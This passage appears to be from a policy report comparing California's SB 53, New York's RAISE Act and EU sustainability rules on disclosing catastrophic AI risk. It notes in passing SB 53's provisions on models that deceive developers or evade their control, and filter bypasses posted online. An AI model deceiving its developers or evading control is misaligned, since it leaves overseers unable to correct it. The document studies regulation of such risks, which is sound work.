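| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
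| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws require a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why.

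A developer must also follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute suggests that developers have an incentive to write vague frameworks, because it is harder to show that they broke a vague commitment.

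The public learns much less about models that a developer uses only internally. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess the risks from internal use, but they send summaries of the results to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements late in the process. This is a serious gap in disclosure about loss of control, which can happen before a model is released.

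The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report that even if nobody is hurt. Most stolen models and near misses fall outside the definition, although they would be among the most useful warnings of a catastrophe.

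The American penalties are tiny for the companies they target. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour, whereas the EU could fine it up to $300 million. California's bill originally set a maximum of $10 million. But SB 53 does not replace other laws, so developers can also be liable under those. In November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

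### Whether Congress will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration wants Congress to pass a law that would do so. In December 2025 the president also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Two draft federal bills from 2026 would override state laws and impose federal duties instead. A House draft released in June would require large developers to disclose "catastrophic" risks and would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft, reported in September, would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

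Neither draft appears to have become law. In November, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill from the incoming Congress would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. The state laws therefore still stand in December 2026, though they may not last long. Congress could not override a duty in EU sustainability law.

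### What counts as a catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, not counting a fall in the value of shares

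The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot use this exclusion just because another company's chatbot provides the same information.

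Multiplying five-point scores for severity and likelihood kept Harm A, the earlier 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths, out of the company's report. SB 53's definition involves no such multiplication. A million deaths is above its threshold of 50, an engineered epidemic is on its list, and tests showing that the model helps with pathogens would make the danger foreseeable.

SB 53 does not define "material". A developer could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance is too small to be material, and the law sets no probability threshold that would rule this out. The RAISE Act originally had a narrower test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Almost no tail risk would meet that test, so New York did well to replace it with California's definition.

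Under the California law, the size of a company and its training run decides whether it has to publish, so the argument over "material" matters less than it would under ESRS 1. A large developer that assesses Harm A under its framework and concludes that the chance is negligible must still summarise the assessment and its result. Under ESRS 1, the same conclusion would normally keep the risk out of the report. This requirement is the California law's best feature for tail risk, because it lets outsiders examine a company's reasons for considering a risk negligible.

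The definition has gaps that a severity score would not have. If a hacker uses a model at every step of an attack on a hospital network, the attack fits none of the listed routes, however many patients die, because a human is directing the work. Harm spread over thousands of separate conversations doesn't count either, because the law requires a single incident. The definition also puts 51 deaths and a million deaths in the same category, so a developer can comply without considering how much worse than 51 deaths an accident could be.

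The EU defines systemic risk more broadly. Its definition covers large negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Signatories to the code must always consider weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other systemic risks. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models and a wider range of harms than any US state law.

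### What the published frameworks contain

Developers were publishing frameworks before any law required them to. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for models that meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The next threshold, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI wrote the framework to prevent "severe harm", which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a far higher level of harm than the one in California's law.

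Anthropic used a similar pair of thresholds in its September 2026 system card and concluded that its model had crossed only the lower one. Such thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a developer can test whether a model crosses them without guessing how many people want to carry out an attack. A sustainability report could use them as its minimum level of evidence.

A few thresholds are numerical. In August 2025 xAI set a goal that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests on dangerous subjects. An advantage of this goal is that an outsider with access to the model could check it. But the figure looks safer than it is, because people can try more than once. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would get through about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a filter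 that stops one version of a question may stop them all.

The most detailed study of the frameworks' quality is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In late 2025 they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to say what capability would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a good deal without new ideas.

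These are harsh standards for a young industry, and SaferAI wants stricter rules. The study also scored frameworks written before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has improved them. But SB 53 would not necessarily raise the scores, because it requires developers to describe their approach to thresholds and safeguards without setting a minimum for either.

### Reports that companies write about themselves

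David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed OpenAI's culture more than a lack of rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

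Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central objection that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach, in which it finds problems after release and improves its safeguards in response, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". This approach can work tolerably well for scams and rude chatbots, where each failure is small and the company can learn from it. It is a bad way to deal with catastrophic risks, because the first failure may kill a million people.

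Robinson is one former employee, and others at OpenAI may see the same facts differently, but few people were better placed to know how the reports were produced. His account suggests that a company can publish a careful report on every launch and still move too fast. That is a reason to doubt that one more document would change much, and also a reason to want someone outside the company to check the reports.

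SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must normally share those concerns with directors every quarter. The final RAISE Act has no such protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

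### What impact materiality would add

Impact materiality would apply to companies that these laws don't cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that rent out computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under ESRS 1, a cloud provider that rents thousands of chips to a developer, or a company that insures the developer, could be connected with the developer's impacts through that business relationship, much as a bank can be connected with its borrower's pollution. An electricity company that lets an AI system run part of its grid would have to consider the danger from that system as part of its own operations.

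Some of these companies know things the public does not. A cloud provider knows how well it protects the models on its computers, and an insurer may have asked a developer detailed questions about its safeguards before setting a premium. But many companies that use AI know very little about tail risk. If every supermarket with a chatbot had to consider catastrophic risks, most would copy a paragraph from their lawyers, as many companies already do in their warnings to investors.

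Requiring disclosure under impact materiality would add little for small developers, whose exclusion is the other large gap in AI safety laws. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million of worldwide revenue, while the EU's sustainability rules for non-EU groups start at €450 million of turnover in the EU alone. A company too small for SB 53's main duties would usually be too small for the EU rules as well.

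For the large developers, the main gain would be making directors responsible for the information. SB 53 does not require a director to sign the framework or the risk summaries, whereas an EU company's directors are collectively responsible for its sustainability report. With an American group, however, the responsibility falls on the directors of its European subsidiary, and only to the best of their knowledge and ability, which is much weaker than a signature from the people who decide when to release a model.

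Sustainability reporting would also add independent checking. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but legislators removed that requirement. New York dropped its audit requirement too, though Illinois kept one for outside evaluation. An auditor providing limited assurance of a sustainability report could ask why a company's published framework and annual report disagreed, though this would not replace a technical audit of the models.

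In a yearly report, a developer could also add up the risks that its model reports treat one at a time. Suppose it has five models on sale, each with a separate 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe. The developer could describe the risk as very low in each model's report, while its total risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year. SB 53 doesn't require that total, whereas a report under ESRS 1 would naturally cover the whole company.

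The report would show catastrophic risk beside the company's other harms, such as its electricity use and the pay of the people who label its data. Readers could see whether the board gives catastrophic risk as much attention as its carbon target. But I would not put much weight on how the report ranks these harms, because common scoring methods handle rare disasters badly.

### The case that it would only duplicate

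Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 writes into law practices that large companies already claim to follow. A developer that sells worldwide will soon write a framework, a risk summary for every model, confidential reports for two states and a fuller report for the EU's AI Office. A sustainability report would repeat many of the same facts for readers, few of whom could judge them.

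A sustainability report would also disclose the risks later than SB 53 does, since SB 53 requires the risk summary by the day a model goes on sale. A report covering 2028 would come out in 2029, when a model released in January 2028 might already be obsolete. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, but it also changes too fast for an annual report.

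Duplicate disclosure could even make the existing documents worse. A company that describes the same risk under two laws with different definitions gives a plaintiff's lawyer two accounts to compare, so its safest response is to make both vaguer.

These objections are strong where the same fact would appear twice, such as a test result for a released model. SB 53 already lets a developer avoid that duplication by meeting its publication duties through a system card, and a sustainability standard could be just as flexible about where the facts appear. The objections are much weaker for a cloud provider that publishes nothing under these laws, and for the results of internal-use assessments, which California and New York keep confidential. The EU's exemption for sensitive information would still let a developer withhold dangerous details of those results.

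## How a disclosure duty could be written, and what speaks against one

A sustainability report could cover risks that AI safety laws leave out, such as those from models that only a developer's own staff use. How much readers would learn depends on how legislators word the duty. They could word it in at least four ways, and one can compare these by applying each to the same imaginary company.

Suppose an American developer sells one model worldwide and reports under ESRS-40a. Over the year, the following happened:

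- In the developer's tests, 5 in 100 novices completed a difficult laboratory task using a search engine, and 20 in 100 did so using the model with its filter off.
- Someone posted a way around the filter online, and the developer took nine days to close it.
- The developer's staff put the chance of the model helping to cause a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000 a year with the filter working and 1 in 100 without it.
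- A biologist whom the developer consulted thought both figures too low.

If the filter was useless for those nine days, the chance for the whole year was about 1 in 2,900, more than three times what it would have been with a working filter.

### Guidance on the present rules

The least ambitious design would leave ESRS 1 unchanged and add guidance saying that severity takes precedence over likelihood whenever a company's product could contribute to mass death, whether or not anyone intended the deaths. That would settle the argument over whether an accident counts as a human rights impact. EFRAG could publish the guidance without a new law, as it did for the 2023 standards.

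The developer now multiplies five-point scores and leaves the risk out. Under the guidance, it would have to report the risk. It would probably write a page about the danger in general terms, the filter, and the board committee that oversees both. It would also choose its own metric, and would be more likely to report the millions of requests its filter had blocked than the nine days.

The sustainability auditor would check the result, and clear guidance would make it easier to object to a scoring method that did not put severity first.

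The guidance is not binding, so the developer could easily evade it by arguing that its evidence is too thin or by ruling out the whole topic early under the top-down approach. Guidance for all industries would also lead many companies to look for catastrophes they could not cause, unless it set a minimum level of evidence.

### A presumption that the risk is material

The law could instead presume that catastrophic AI risk is material for every frontier developer. A developer that disagreed could leave the risk out but would have to publish its reasons. The 2023 ESRS treated climate change similarly. A company that judged climate immaterial had to explain why in detail and describe what could change its conclusion. EFRAG still uses a softer presumption for the general part of every report, describing that part's requirements as "likely to result in material information for all undertakings".

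The main advantage of a presumption is that a developer that runs no tests would still have to report, because it would have no evidence to rebut the presumption. Under the present materiality test, such a developer has little to report and can look safer than a careful competitor.

The imaginary developer would find it hard to rebut the presumption, since its own tests show that four times as many novices succeed with the model. It could rely on the filter and publish the 1 in 10,000 figure, but the auditor could then ask how the nine days affected that figure. Reporting the risk would probably be easier. A developer whose tests had found that the model gave novices no such advantage could rebut the presumption in a paragraph.

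The EU's AI Office could compare the published rebuttals with the full model reports it already receives. It would do this better than most auditors, but it would need a mandate.

Companies could evade the duty by copying one another's rebuttals or by staying just below the threshold for a frontier developer. Legislators could make copying harder by listing what a rebuttal must contain, starting with test results from a model without its filters. Reusing the AI Act's definition of a model with systemic risk would at least avoid a second argument about where to set the threshold.

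A presumption for frontier developers alone might also need new legislation, because the Omnibus I Directive removed the European Commission's power to adopt reporting standards for individual sectors. A rule for any company whose tests show that its product could help cause mass death would avoid this problem, and would also cover firms that make DNA to order. But a company could escape that rule by not testing, which the presumption is meant to prevent.

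### An account of the assessment, without a probability

A third design would require every frontier developer to describe how it assessed catastrophic risk, even if it concluded that the risk was immaterial. The developer would report the outcomes it considered, the tests it ran, the safeguards it relied on, the people it consulted and whether they disagreed, and what evidence would change its conclusion. It would not have to state a probability.

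The developer would write that novices did better with the model, that it relies on a filter, and that an outside biologist thought the danger was greater than its own staff did. Readers would learn about the nine days when safeguards failed only if the duty also required the developer to report such failures.

This design suits auditors better than the others because they can check an account of a process against the minutes and test records in the company's files, without having to decide whether the biologist was right.

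The account would have to go in the general description of how the company assesses materiality. If it belonged to a topic, the ban on immaterial information would prevent a developer that judged the topic immaterial from including it as an ordinary disclosure. A willing developer could provide the account before this change, because paragraph 108 of ESRS 1 lets a company add immaterial information that "a specific user" needs, provided the company labels it clearly. A pension fund, for example, could write to a developer and ask for the account.

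Many developers will already have put some of these facts in a system card. ESRS 1 lists the documents a company may refer to instead of repeating their contents, including its financial statements and its report on directors' pay. System cards are not on the list, and a listed document qualifies only if the relevant part has had at least the same level of assurance as the rest of the sustainability report. The EU would have to change these rules to avoid making developers publish the same facts twice.

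A company could evade the duty by describing its committees instead of the risks. A statement such as "Our responsible AI council met six times" may be true and easy to audit, but readers can't tell from it whether the model is dangerous.

### Tests against common scenarios

The most demanding design would use scenario analysis, as climate reporting does, but a public body would set the scenarios and every developer would publish its results. The European Banking Authority runs a similar exercise every two years, testing large banks against the same hypothetical recession. The banks calculate their losses, supervisors challenge the calculations, and the public can compare the results.

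Each developer would report on a scenario in which a way around the filter spreads online. It would state how long it took to notice and fix the problem in a drill, how long any real case took that year, and how much the model could help a novice in the meantime. The imaginary developer would have to report its nine days and the rise from 5 to 20 novices in 100. If a competitor needed two days, the developer's managers would have a response time to improve.

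The public body could repeat some of the tests itself, so this design allows the best checking of the four. It also needs the most preparation, because the body would need skilled staff, secure access to the models and new scenarios almost every year.

A developer could cheat by preparing for the test and neglecting everything else. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The public body could keep some scenarios secret until the test, but developers would still have no duty to mention a danger that the body had not thought of.

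The table shows what readers would learn about the imaginary developer under each design.

| | Guidance | Presumption | Account of the assessment | Common scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps novices | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The filter failed for nine days | Only if the developer volunteers it | Perhaps, if the auditor asks | Only if the duty covers failures | Yes |
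| The biologist disagreed | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Staff estimated 1 in 10,000 | No | Only in a rebuttal | No | No |

The staff's estimate would rarely appear, but little would be lost because nobody can check it. The disagreement and the nine days are more useful, and a reader would need both an account and a common scenario to be fairly sure of seeing them. The account would also let a developer describe dangers that the scenarios miss.

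### Whether anyone would learn anything

The most common complaint about such a duty is that lawyers would fill the reports with boilerplate. This is a fair prediction for any duty that requires companies to answer an open-ended question, as their warnings to investors about AI have shown.

Specific questions are the best remedy for boilerplate. Asking how long a fix took, for example, calls for an answer such as "we took nine days to close the gap" rather than "we maintain robust safeguards", which could go into any developer's report. As a rough test, a regulator could send back any passage that a competitor could publish unchanged. ESRS 1 also gives auditors grounds to object to padding, because it treats material information as obscured when immaterial information hides it.

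Shared scenarios would be the most effective option against boilerplate, and guidance the least. Most people would not read even good figures, but one specialist journalist or insurer comparing them could be enough to embarrass the slowest developer.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

A report on catastrophic risk could help someone cause a catastrophe. It might reveal which step of making a toxin the model explains well, or which wording gets past the filter. Paragraph 100 of ESRS 1 allows a company to withhold four kinds of information:

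- classified information
- trade secrets, such as technical know-how
- information that another law protects, or that could endanger the privacy or security of a person or the security of an organisation
- in exceptional cases, information that would seriously damage the company's commercial position

The last of these has the strictest conditions. Readers must still be able to get a fair and balanced understanding of the company's material impacts, and the company must have found no other way to publish the information, such as in aggregated form. A company cannot justify the omission by the fact that competitors outside the EU do not have to publish the same information. For all four kinds, paragraph 101 requires the company to make every reasonable effort to keep the rest of the disclosure relevant.

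Under these rules, the imaginary developer could withhold the laboratory instructions and the wording that got past its filter. It would have no good reason to withhold the nine days or the novices' success rate, since neither teaches anybody how to make a weapon. EFRAG seems to have written the rule on personal security with a threatened employee in mind, so the EU should state that the rule also protects the public.

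The exemption for trade secrets is a bigger loophole. It lacks the condition about a fair and balanced understanding, and a developer might claim that its filter's failure rate is technological information with commercial value. The developer has to admit each omission from a required item, but in an entity-specific disclosure it largely chooses the items itself, so it can avoid the admission by never listing the failure rate. A fixed list of items would make the omission visible.

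Some danger would remain even with these omissions. If one developer's report showed that it took weeks to fix its filters while others took days, an attacker would know which model to try. An annual report would normally appear long after the developer had fixed a particular gap, but the developer may still be slow to fix new ones. A public body could see such figures immediately and delay publication until the developer had become faster.

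### Lawsuits and exaggeration

A company that describes the dangers it creates gives evidence to anyone who later sues it. The economist Kip Viscusi (2000) gave mock jurors cases about car safety and found that they tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives the measure would save. A careful developer could therefore do worse in court than one that had never made such a comparison, and its lawyers would advise it to write as little as possible.

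American aviation law offers a partial answer. Lawyers in a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators collected. Legislators could protect a developer's published judgements in a similar way but still allow its test results as evidence. A developer that hid a failed test would then gain nothing from the protection.

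The EU could not offer this protection by itself, because it cannot tell a court in California what evidence to admit. American developers would still worry about their European reports until American law changed. Leaving the probability out of those reports would reduce the problem.

Companies might also exaggerate their risks, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. ESRS 1 requires a "complete, neutral and accurate" account, which rules out overstatement as well as understatement. An auditor could do little about a vague claim that a model might change the course of history. But if every developer published results from the same test of how much its model helped novices, a developer with a result of 20 in 100 could not easily imply that it was 60. A high result might still attract some investors, but it would also draw attention from regulators and insurers.

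### Pressure for less reporting

The EU has spent the past two years cutting its reporting rules, so any new duty would struggle to win support. The revised standards should reduce each company's reporting costs by more than 30%, according to Black Sun Global (2026), an agency that advises companies on their reports. Businesses can reasonably ask why the EU should remove hundreds of disclosures about ordinary matters and then add one about an event that may never happen.

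The best reply is that the new duty would cover very few companies. Frontier developers already pay for most of the tests, so writing up the results would add little cost. Broad guidance would be harder to defend on these grounds, because thousands of companies would have to read it to determine that it did not apply to them.

Some regulators objected to parts of the cuts. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, supported simpler standards but wanted some permanent exemptions to become temporary, including the one for information that is too costly to obtain, according to RegAlert's *ESMA Opinion on Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). The final standards set no end date for that exemption. A time limit would have stopped a developer from saying indefinitely that proper testing was too expensive. European Central Bank staff objected that investors would lose information,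 as Segal (2026) reported in *ECB warns simplified EU Sustainability Reporting Standards significantly reduce transparency for investors*.

The dispute also covered human rights. Frank Bold, a public interest law organisation, complained that where the European Commission overrode its technical advisers, it seemed to have listened to those who wanted less transparency, including on human rights. Frank Bold still thought the standards had kept their "core integrity". The Commission must consult the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) about these standards, and FRA gave an opinion on the simplified draft in February 2026. FRA would be a good body to decide whether mass death from an AI accident is a human rights impact, since its view would carry more weight than a developer's.

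People who want AI in sustainability reports do not necessarily want this duty. In *AI-Related Risk*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Witzel and Bhargava (2023) argued for overseeing AI through ESG, the environmental, social and governance factors that many investors consider. They considered AI's risks unusual because of its speed and scale, the power it gives its users, the way systems change over their lifetime, and the ethical issues it raises. They wanted the ISSB's standards to cover these risks so that finance chiefs would be accountable for monitoring them.

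But Witzel and Bhargava limited their paper to financial materiality. They described the wider risks as "prefinancial", meaning they should eventually affect a company's value. That applies to a biased hiring tool that leads to lawsuits but not to a catastrophe, so their argument supports better reporting to investors much more than an impact duty. Both worked for a company that sells AI governance software, which gives them some interest in the answer.

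### Compelled speech in the United States

In the US, a company can also object that a disclosure duty forces it to speak. The First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. To compel commercial speech, which usually means speech that bears on a sale or an investment, the government needs a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it. For most other speech, it needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, a stricter test that few laws survive.

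Two California climate laws have become the main test of how this applies to sustainability reports. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to describe the financial risks climate change poses to them. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

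The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing that investors' "curiosity" could not justify compelled speech and that nobody had shown the laws would do much to reduce emissions (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A district judge refused to block either law, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended SB 261 in November 2025. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the suspension because companies would otherwise have had to make statements "that can't be undone".

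On 9 November 2026, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit allowed part of SB 253 to proceed and found the rest of SB 253 and all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional. Nobody has applied the ruling to AI yet, so the last column of this table is a comparison and not part of the decision.

| Disclosure | Ruling | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | May proceed | Test results; days taken to fix a filter |
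| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3) | Likely unconstitutional | What customers might do with a model |
| Financial risks from climate change (SB 261) | Likely unconstitutional | The probability of a catastrophe; whether it is material |

The majority treated a company's own emissions as facts that investors could use. It compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets" and noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it thought SB 261 made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question".

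Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and to judge how climate change should influence their plans. The court considered these predictions and judgements to be opinions on a politically disputed subject. The Scope 3 requirement failed partly because companies would have had to rely on other people's data or industry averages, which the court did not think accurate enough.

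Any American law that required an AI developer to publish its chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore be legally vulnerable. The figure would be a prediction on a politically disputed subject, based on expert surveys and the developer's guess at its own share of the worldwide risk. Such an estimate is far less accurate than an industry average for emissions. A presumption of materiality would also be vulnerable, because it would make a company either call its own product a catastrophic danger or argue publicly that it wasn't.

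Results from common scenarios would have a better chance. The number of days it took to fix a filter is a fact about the developer's own operations, and a customer could use that number when deciding whether to buy access to the model. An account of the assessment falls in between, because a list of tests is factual but an explanation of why the danger is acceptable is an opinion.

Even a duty to disclose facts would need evidence that it works. The court accepted studies showing that mandatory reporting of Scope 1 and 2 emissions had reduced them, and it faulted California for having no such evidence for Scope 3. No study shows that publishing AI test results reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how one could. A state might instead have to show that publication made developers fix their filters faster.

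The ruling is not final. The Ninth Circuit decided only whether the laws should take effect while the case continues, and the district court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it cannot, the whole law could fall. According to WilmerHale, the deadline for asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case was about 23 November, and apparently no news outlet had reported a request by early December.

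An AI case before the same court may show how far the reasoning extends. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A district judge found in March that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

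Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that the appeal could undo other disclosure laws, presumably including SB 53. The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supports AB 2013 even though its main purpose is defending free speech. It argues that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions. LawAI thinks AI transparency laws remain viable but warns that drafting choices matter more than many policymakers assume.

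The First Amendment does not bind the EU, so an American developer cannot use it to challenge an EU disclosure duty on its Dublin subsidiary. The EU's charter protects free expression, but in 2016 the EU's highest court upheld a law requiring health warnings over 65% of the front and back of cigarette packs. The EU therefore has more freedom than California to require companies to give opinions about uncertain risks, though it might still prefer to require facts, which are easier to compare and audit.

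### Licences and liability

Some people would prefer the government to regulate what developers do rather than what they publish. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured an agency that would license the most capable models. A developer that needed a licence could not keep selling a model with a weak filter just by describing the filter in its annual report. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also lends this approach some support, because the court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly and leave companies' speech alone.

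Disclosure could make behaviour worse. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid advisers to make other people overestimate the value of jars of coins. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who could keep it secret, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. People at an AI developer might likewise feel that they had done their duty once they had warned everyone. However, disclosure seems to have made American mines safer, and mining companies resemble AI developers more closely than students in an experiment do.

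Licensing would require the regulator to decide how safe a model must be, and a mistake could keep useful models off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. Large developers could probably afford the process more easily than new competitors.

Liability leaves that decision to the developer and makes it pay when things go wrong. Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, but courts would first have to learn that a near miss had happened, and companies rarely volunteer this. A duty to report failed safeguards would help, though it would also make developers more anxious about what they wrote.

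The EU could legally require both a report and a licence. The political risk is that legislators will require only the report, which is cheaper, and consider the matter settled. But a regulator that wanted to limit how long a filter could stay broken would first need to know how long developers take to fix one, and most developers do not currently have to disclose this.
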